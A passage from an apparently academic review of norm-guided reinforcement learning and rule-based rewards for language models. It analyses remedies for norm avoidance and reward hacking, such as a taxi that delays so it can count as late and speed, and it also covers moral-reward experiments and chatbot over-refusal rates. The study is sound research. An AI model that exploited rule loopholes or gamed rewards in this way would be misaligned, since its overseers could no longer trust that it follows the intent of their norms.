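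Escaping a norm sometimes needs no excuse. For example, a driver may leave a road with a 50 kph limit and take a motorway to drive faster. The limit exists to keep the first road safe, and the driver is no longer on it.

The definition gives the right answer here only if the designer words the norm suitably. The norm "do not exceed 50 kph on this road" stops being relevant when the driver leaves the road, and no exception has cancelled it. But if the norm is "do not exceed 50 kph" with an exception for motorways, the driver cancels it by taking the motorway. Driving there at 100 kph then counts as norm avoidance if the slower road also leads to the destination, although both versions allow the same speeds on the same roads. Alcaraz lists as unsolved the related problem of telling an exception from a duty that holds only until something outweighs it. Solving it would probably take more expert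 knowledge than the proposed remedies use.

### Learning who cancelled the norm

The remedies add more Q-functions to norm-guided learning. After each step, the agent receives two numbers for every norm. C is −1 if it did not comply and 0 if it did. D is −1 if an exception has cancelled the norm and 0 if not. Together they determine whether there was a violation:

V = min(0, C − D)

Speeding while the norm is in force gives min(0, −1 − 0) = −1. Speeding while late gives min(0, −1 + 1) = 0.

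The agent learns a Q-function for each of these quantities, but it does not add up the values along the route as ordinary Q-learning does. It keeps the worst one:

Q_D(s, a) ← Q_D(s, a) + α · [ min(D, max Q_D(s′, a′)) − Q_D(s, a) ]

Alcaraz uses the minimum of D instead of the sum because a cancelled norm stays cancelled, so D is −1 at every later step. With a sum, a route with six such steps would score −6 and one with four would score −4, so the agent would seem more responsible for the cancellation just because it took the longer route. With the minimum, both score −1. For violations, however, the minimum means that an agent that has to break a norm once gets no further penalty for breaking it again. Alcaraz therefore allows a sum for violations when their number matters.

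An agent is responsible for cancelling a norm if it could have taken an action with a higher Q_D, meaning one that made the cancellation less likely. Suppose the taxi can deliver its passenger before evening only if it leaves now. Leaving has a Q_D of 0 and waiting has a Q_D of −1, so a taxi that waits is responsible. The agent remembers this for the rest of the run.

The agent can then learn one more quantity, C†, which is −1 only when it fails to comply with a norm it was responsible for cancelling. This takes a second stage of training, because C† depends on Q_C and Q_D.

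The test for responsibility is as sensitive to small errors in the Q-values as plain lexicographic selection, so a tiny error in Q_D can make an agent count as responsible. The agent's state also has to include its memory, just as it includes the automaton in a restraining bolt, because the agent should respond differently to the same blocked road depending on who blocked it.

### Three remedies

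*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) presented a range of remedies and benchmark cases before the thesis appeared. The thesis describes three remedies, all using lexicographic selection.

**Lex** first minimises norm violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms the agent itself cancelled, and finally maximises reward. It requires information about when norms lapse, but the designer doesn't have to specify which states are goals.

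**Lex-C** adds two criteria ranked just above reward. The agent first maximises the number of goals it expects to reach, then minimises all non-compliance, including with cancelled norms, no matter who cancelled them. Because goals rank above general compliance, a car on a blocked road with no detour will use the pavement. If there is a detour, the car takes it, because general compliance ranks above reward. The designer has to label the goals, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each, without discounting, so that distant goals count in full.

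**Lex-O** uses the same order and labels, but it also allows for a legitimate reason to cancel a norm. It excuses later non-compliance if the agent was on the best route to some goal and that route involved neither a violation nor non-compliance with a norm the agent had cancelled. The agent has to remember this excuse too.

### Six small tests

Alcaraz compared the remedies in six tiny worlds without randomness. The worlds cover the possible combinations of three factors: who cancels the norm, whether a compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the agent has another goal that requires cancelling the norm.

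| Case | Cancelled by | Compliant route | Other goal | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car meets a blocked road | Outside cause | No | No | Use the pavement |
| 2. The same, with a longer way round | Outside cause | Yes | No | Take the longer way |
| 3. A household uses too little shared energy so that it may buy from the national grid | Agent | No | No | Use the normal amount and buy nothing |
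| 4. A household uses less shared energy to help its neighbours | Agent | No | Yes | Share, then buy |
| 5. A tram waits for more passengers, then speeds because it is late | Agent | Yes | No | Leave on time |
| 6. The same, at a busy stop where serving more people is a goal | Agent | Yes | Yes | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop |

The baseline, the policy with the highest reward, behaved correctly only in case 1. Lex was correct in four of the six cases. It failed in case 2, where it did not count driving on the pavement against the car because the car had not caused the obstruction. Lex-C corrected this and was correct in five cases. Both Lex and Lex-C failed in case 4, where the household shared its energy but then bought none. Lex-O was correct in all six. When a method rated two routes as equally good, Alcaraz judged the method by the worse one, so luck did not raise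 these scores.

The baseline is a weak comparison because it ignores norms. In cases 3, 4 and 6 it broke the norm, which earlier norm-guided agents would not do. The thesis does not test such an agent, but its behaviour is largely predictable because it chooses actions by fewest violations first and then by highest reward. It would use the pavement in cases 1 and 2, buy energy after using too little in case 3, and speed after waiting in cases 5 and 6. It would get one case right, or two if sharing energy earns enough reward in case 4, so the remedies would still have a clear advantage.

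Case 4 also involves a moral judgment. Alcaraz thinks the household may benefit from the exception that its generosity created, but accepts that others may disagree. Those who do would judge Lex-C correct in all six cases.

The cases come from the same factors as the definition, so these results confirm that the remedies do what the definition requires. They are much weaker evidence that the remedies would work in larger worlds. Alcaraz does not report running the remedies on the taxi that revealed the problem, and writes that no existing method can ensure the absence of norm avoidance.

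Where chance can lead to violations, all three remedies could produce another agent that never moves, like the Pac-Man in the large maze, because they put avoiding violations ahead of reaching any goal. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for such cases, which would also allow some norm avoidance.

### Whether readable rules make loopholes easier to repair

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* claims that argumentation makes reward hacking easier to detect and repair. It illustrates this with an imaginary household that hoards energy, whereas the taxi is a real case.

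The taxi example supports the claim only in part. The taxi's reward and violation count were both perfect, so neither revealed the problem. Alcaraz noticed that the taxi was waiting only by watching it in a separate run after training. The rules then made the explanation easy to find, because one counts an evening journey with a passenger as "late" and another lets lateness cancel the speed limit. But a record of active arguments would look much the same for a taxi delayed by traffic. To distinguish waiting from a traffic delay, the designer would also need to know what the taxi could have done earlier.

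In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues penalised violations instead of rewarding compliance because of a related fault. Their agent was a merchant that gathers resources and sells them at a market. When a restraining bolt rewarded the merchant for complying with norms, it prolonged its journeys and got stuck in cycles.

They explain this with a small example. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers, and a norm forbids taking wood from trees. It also earns r points for every step without a violation. Starting in an area with bandits, it has three main options:

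- It can fight its way out, take only ore and go to the market.
- It can take both ore and wood.
- It can stay among the bandits and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, which ends the run with a penalty of 50.

With a discount factor of 0.9, taking only ore is better than also taking wood only if r is above 103.14. But taking only ore is better than staying with the bandits only if r is below 59.99, so no value of r makes it better than both alternatives.

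Neufeld and colleagues attributed the problem to the rule's logical form, because "if you are at a tree, do not extract" is true at every step the merchant spends away from trees. If the merchant is penalised for violations instead, any penalty above 103.14 makes taking only ore the best option.

This is good evidence that a formal rule can help experts diagnose a fault, but weaker evidence that readable rules are better than numerical ones. A programmer could also have found the fault in a line of code that adds r points for each step without a violation. The repair changed how compliance affected the reward, while the norm about trees stayed the same.

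With explicit rules, designers can count how often an agent relies on each exception, which they can't do with a single reward number. In Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a norm forbade eating ghosts, but a permission exempted blue ones. Agents using deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, used the permission 1.90 times per game. Agents trained without norms ate 1.85 blue ghosts per game. The permission had no conditions to exploit, so using it was not norm avoidance. If an exception did have conditions, a sharp rise in its use during training would be a reason to investigate.

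Designers can also look for loopholes before training by listing the facts that trigger each exception and marking those the agent can influence. The taxi can influence whether it has a passenger, but not whether it is evening. This check would have flagged the lateness rule, though it would also flag many harmless exceptions.

A direct test would give two groups the same misbehaving agents. One group would also get the argumentation graphs and a record of which arguments were active. The other would get well-documented numerical code that produces identical rewards, and a record of those rewards. Researchers could measure how many loopholes each group found and how long it took, then retrain the agents with each group's repairs to see whether new loopholes appeared. The participants should not have written the rules, and some rule sets should be large, since almost any format is readable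 when it has only three norms.

### Whether careful drafting would be enough

The taxi's lateness rule was crude, and a better one would help, but the taxi could still exploit it. If the rule required the taxi to have collected its passenger before evening, the taxi could wait until shortly before then and still make most of the journey at speed. The designer could instead define lateness as missing a promised arrival time, but the taxi would still gain by starting late unless the reward penalized lateness heavily, and rewording the norm does not change the reward. Removing the exception would close the loophole, but taxis with a genuine reason for being late would also lose the exception.

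The merchant is a clearer counterexample because its ban on taking wood was exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent still found a way to profit from the ban.

Drafting norms also requires designers to predict what a learner will discover. Alcaraz argues that it is hard to foresee which behaviour will be optimal under an abstract norm, which is why designers use a learner. Prediction is even harder with several agents. One household could use up the shared energy so that its neighbour falls short and is allowed to buy from the national grid, and the two could then divide what the neighbour bought. The neighbour would not have caused the shortage, and the first household would have bought nothing. Alcaraz warns that the remedies do not cover such collaboration, because they only check whether an agent cancelled a norm for itself.

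Lex-C and Lex-O also depend on how someone writes the list of goals. If the list omits serving more people at a busy stop, Lex-O has no basis for excusing a tram that waits there. If a taxi company adds evening pick-ups to the list, Lex-O could treat the taxi's wait as legitimate.

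## Moral rules in text games and language models

Alcaraz's taxi has eight moves, and its simulator provides every fact needed to apply the norms. In a text game or a conversation, an agent can do almost anything it can put into words, and nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance. Researchers have approached such settings gradually, starting with games so simple that a moral theory can be written as one line of arithmetic.

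### Moral theories as rewards

In a social dilemma, temptation or fear can lead each player to act selfishly, but everyone does better if they all cooperate than if they all act selfishly. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

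Two Q-learning agents play 10,000 rounds. Each observes only what both players did in the previous round, so its Q-table has four rows and two columns. A selfish agent's reward is its own payoff. The moral agents receive a different reward in its place:

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
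| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs / sum of the payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward, plus half a kindness reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |

The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated with each other in all 100 runs, but they also cooperated with the selfish agent, which exploited them every time. Against it, they earned 1 point per round, when they could have earned 2 by defecting.

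The formulas explain most of this. The next table gives each agent's reward in a round when its partner defects, assuming that the partner also defected in the round before:

| Agent | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian agent lets its partner exploit it because the partner gains 2 points for every point the agent gives up. The kind agent ignores what its partner does.

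The deontological agent's constant cooperation is harder to explain, since its norm does not require it to cooperate with a defector. Both actions earn 0 against a defector. All Q-values start at 0 and cooperating never brings this agent a penalty, so both actions keep a Q-value of exactly 0 in that situation. The agent therefore probably cooperates because of the way the program breaks ties. If the program broke them at random, the agent would defect about half the time.

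Only the equality agent defended itself against the selfish agent, defecting in every run. But two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of their runs, because 2 points each is as equal as 3 points each. The equity reward in the smart grid had the same weakness. The equality agent also exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this exploitation to slow learning, and with more rounds the agent gradually became cooperative.

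Changing the payoffs changed the selfish agent's behaviour too. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and the selfish agent cooperated with the four most cooperative types in over 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays each player more than any other outcome, and the figure rose to over 55%. A moral reward that is safe in one game can therefore leave an agent defenceless in another. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing selfish and moral objectives and leave open what would happen if agents followed a norm of punishing defectors.

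These results come from isolated pairs. In larger mixed populations, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found that certain types of moral agent can steer selfish ones towards cooperation. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, report a similar effect among language-model agents playing a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single aligned agent spread cooperative behaviour to untrained agents just by talking to them.

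### From a Q-table to a language model

A Q-table for the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't apply to other games. A language model reads both the situation and its options as text, so a value it learns in one game might carry over to the next. The researchers who ran the Q-learning experiments later tested this by further training, or fine-tuning, a small language model on a repeated social dilemma with moral rewards, including utilitarian and deontological ones. They then had the model play other games defined by a table of payoffs.

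*MoralReason* (2025) says that the model applied its moral framework in the other games, but that this is weak evidence of generalisation because those games were so similar to the training game. It also objects that the reward depended only on the model's choices, which makes it hard to tell how the model reached them. It proposes rewarding the moral reasoning as well as the decision.

*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer between less similar tasks. In it, a model trained with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when training used repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to pay into a common fund. Two-player games of reciprocity, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not produce the effect. The games also had to match the model's ability.

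A moral formula can also shape a model without serving as a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses one formula for a selfish player and another for a morally motivated player to calculate the best choices in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. It then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate those choices. The model doesn't have to find them by trial and error, but the method requires a problem small enough for someone to calculate the best choices in advance.

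Language models without such training do not reliably behave morally when they would gain by acting otherwise. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests this with MoralSim, which places models in social dilemmas with a moral side, such as whether to pay to protect users' privacy. According to the summary in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), GPT-4o-mini behaved most morally and Qwen3-235B-A22B least, and no model stayed moral consistently when the incentives favoured acting otherwise. All the models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in public goods games, possibly because a public goods game lets a player be partly moral by making a small contribution. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

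### A conscience for text adventures

In a text adventure, the player types commands such as "open the door" and reads what happens next. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s into a moral test called Jiminy Cricket, which is unrelated to Jiminy, the stakeholder advisor. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. They marked every point where something morally significant happens and graded it from 1 to 3. Theft, for example, is graded 2 and murder 3.

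The points awarded in the games are a poor guide to whether an action is moral. When Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert players' routes through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

Their agent uses a language model to suggest commands and a neural-network version of Q-learning to choose among them. A classifier, a separate network trained on everyday moral judgments, reads each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scores how immoral it is. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the program lowers the command's Q-value:

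Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if immorality(a) > τ, and Q(c, a) otherwise

Here c is the text the agent has read and a is the command. A penalty of 10 effectively bans the command. The table gives the average results. The "perfect judge" uses the annotators' own marks instead of the classifier, and the immorality score is the sum of the grades of all actions in an episode that harm others.

| | No conscience | Classifier | Perfect judge | Human expert |
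|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 3.13 | 1.90 | 0.13 | 14.12 |
| Share of the game completed | 3.68% | 3.64% | 3.52% | 100% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the reduction was 64%, apparently because they divided the drop of 1.23 by the lower score instead of the higher one. They also claim an improvement in 23 games, but their results for the individual games show 22. Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for just over half of the total reduction. Without those two games, immorality fell by about 26%.

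The agents also completed less than 4% of a game on average, and no more than about 15% of any game, so the results do not show that an agent that plays well can have a conscience without making less progress. The experts' immorality score of 14.12 suggests that finishing these games requires some immoral actions, even though their routes include few unnecessary ones. A more capable agent would reach the points where progress requires an immoral action, and would have to choose between the two.

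Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each action judged immoral. With the perfect judge, this left an immorality score of 1.26, compared with 0.13 for lowering the Q-values directly. With the classifier, the scores were 2.15 and 1.90. Lowering the Q-values worked better here, but the reward penalty of 0.5 was mild, while the Q-value penalty of 10 amounted to a ban, so the comparison does not show which method is better. They also point out that changing the reward has the advantage of taking an action's consequences into account.

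### Learned and symbolic judges

The perfect judge resembles a symbolic one, because people labeled what counts as immoral at each point in the program. The same labels determine both what the agent may do and how moral it was, so the perfect judge's score of 0.13 is less impressive than it looks. But the gap between 0.13 and 1.90 shows that most of the remaining immorality came from mistakes by the classifier, which was only 63.4% accurate on a hard set of moral questions.

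Building the perfect judge took six months and covers only 25 games, whereas a classifier can judge any command in any game. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) notes more generally that systems that infer morals from human behaviour or text may adapt better and pick up preferences that are hard to write down.

A learned moral classifier makes different mistakes from a symbolic judge. The Jiminy Cricket classifier receives only the command, so "I take the lantern" gets the same score whether the owner has offered the lantern or is asleep. In an argumentation graph, a designer could add the argument "the owner agreed", which would attack the accusation of theft. Giving the classifier more of the story might help, but nobody could locate the exception in its network or check that it applied only to this case. Correcting the classifier would require new examples and retraining,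 which could change its verdicts on other commands.

Symbolic rules are easier to repair, but they need testing too, as LAJIMA's loopholes showed.

Thresholds hid small improvements from the learner in LAJIMA, but in Jiminy Cricket, which uses a learned judge, a threshold improved the results. Using the classifier's raw score instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised immorality from 1.90 to 2.42 and reduced progress from 3.64% to 3.08%. The raw scores are noisy, and a threshold removes much of the noise.

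Both kinds of judge can have the weakness of reducing morality to a single score. Sagar's *Patronus* instead uses five scores for agents in text games: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. This gives a learned judge some of the structure of LAJIMA's separate judges, although nobody can inspect how it arrives at each score.

### Steering an agent after training

A later collection of text games, MACHIAVELLI, has 134 games and labels for behaviour such as deception, killing and seeking power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used it to test whether a learned judge can steer an agent that has already finished training. They trained Q-learning agents to collect points, then mixed each agent's choices with those of classifiers that recognise particular kinds of behaviour:

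P(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

Both terms are probabilities of choosing action a. At α = 0 the classifiers have no influence, and at α = 1 they alone determine the probabilities. Unlike a normative supervisor, this method doesn't remove any actions. If the agent would kill a guard with 90% probability and the classifiers give that action 10%, at α = 0.5 it still kills the guard half the time.

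For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues included an agent with an artificial conscience, which lowers Q-values during training, much as in Jiminy Cricket. The table gives averages for ten games, with violations scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.67 | 162 |
| The same, steered at α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
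| The same, steered at α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65 | 106 |

Steering at α = 0.5 reduced violations to the random agent's level but also removed about 80% of the agent's lead in points over the random agent. The agent with a conscience committed slightly more violations and kept 89% of the lead. Pac-Man's supervisor had a similar problem, because an agent trained without a judge does not plan for the judge's verdicts.

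The total is somewhat unfair to steering, because it averages agents that were each steered against one kind of behaviour but counts every kind. Steering can do much better on the targeted behaviour. At α = 1, it reduced killing to 50 and deception to 65, compared with 102 and 98 for the agent with a conscience. But the agent's own Q-values no longer matter at that setting, and it scored no more points than the random agent. At α = 0.5, deception fell to 79 while killing stayed at 101.

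The practical advantage of steering is that it doesn't require retraining the agent, so an operator who cares more about deception than trespassing can change the classifiers or α at any time. The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy, but like any learned model, they can be wrong about an important case.

### Written rules for a chatbot

When a chatbot answers, its action is an entire reply, so no one could score every action in advance. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break the judgment into small questions instead. Working at OpenAI, they wanted a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing harmless ones. The method works as follows:

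1. People write propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
2. They write rules that rank combinations of propositions. If the chatbot should refuse a request, an ideal reply refuses without judging the user, a less good reply refuses but is judgmental, and an unacceptable one complies.
3. A language model called the grader reads each reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The program also combines these into probabilities for classes such as "ideal".
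4. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model, a network that predicts how helpful people would find the reply.

The total reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + … + w_N·φ_N

where each φ is one of the probabilities and each w is its weight. There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on what kind of reply the rules require. The chatbot then learns from R with a method called PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of learning Q-values.

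Nobody has to choose the weights by hand. A language model writes several replies to each request, from ideal to unacceptable, and the program adjusts the weights until better replies beat worse ones by at least 1 point. For each pair, the error to reduce is

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the reward model gives a polite refusal 2 points and a judgmental one 3. The grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.05 for the first and 0.9 for the second. With a weight of −1 on that proposition, the totals are 1.95 and 2.1, so the worse reply still scores higher and the error is 1.15. With a weight of −3, the totals are 1.85 and 0.3, so the polite refusal scores 1.55 higher and the error is 0.

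This resembles how Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate a sufficient weight for moral rewards, but it lacks their guarantee. The weights are known to work only for replies like those in the data.

### What stays symbolic

The propositions and rankings are still explicit rules, and so is the policy that matches requests to kinds of reply. For example, a request about self-harm may call for a refusal that acknowledges the user's distress. A reader can see that the rules rank a refusal lower if it uses judgmental language, and can object to that rule or change it. Refitting the weights after a change takes a few minutes on a laptop, though the chatbot also needs retraining.

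The verdict on each proposition is not symbolic, so if the grader labels a reply judgmental, there is no rule to explain why. A taxi whose facts come from a classifier has the same limit. Propositions also cannot cancel one another the way arguments can, so the writers have to build every exception into the ranking or give it its own category.

The largest of four graders judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. These figures may overstate the graders' accuracy, because Mu and colleagues measured them on the same 518 hand-labelled replies they had used to refine the grader's instructions. With smaller graders, the trained chatbot stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

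A grader can also be unreliable when a rule is irrelevant. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of applying a rule about protecting animals to a conversation about cybercrime. It therefore uses the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" as the score, which stays close to 0 if the grader has little reason to give either answer. LAJIMA's judges had a neutral label for the same purpose.

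### How the rule-trained chatbot was tested

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots. The first learned only from helpfulness ratings, the second also learned from human safety ratings, and the third learned from helpfulness ratings and the rules. Researchers judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. The F1 score is a kind of average that is high only if both percentages are high.

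| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules clearly produced a better balance than the human ratings. Their lead of 1.3 points over helpfulness alone is less certain, because each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. The difference between those two was clearer on a collection of unsafe requests from real users. By the automatic measure based on the propositions, 69% of replies from the chatbot trained only for helpfulness contained no unsafe content, compared with 96% for the one trained with rules and 99.8% for the one trained on human ratings.

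The first chatbot trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before making the comparison. The rules make this mistake easier to avoid, since the program can generate as many examples of each kind of reply as it needs.

Some of the automatic tests use the same propositions as the reward, so errors that the grader makes in both could go unnoticed. Mu and colleagues therefore tested on different requests and added two independent safety classifiers, along with the human judgments. Both classifiers also rated the chatbot trained with rules as much safer than the one trained only for helpfulness. The smart grid experiments had no outside check on their judges' scores.

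The human evaluators were members of the research team who knew the policy well. Their judgments show how closely the chatbot followed the policy, but not whether users or the wider public would agree with it. Mu and colleagues assume that the people affected have already settled what the policy should be.
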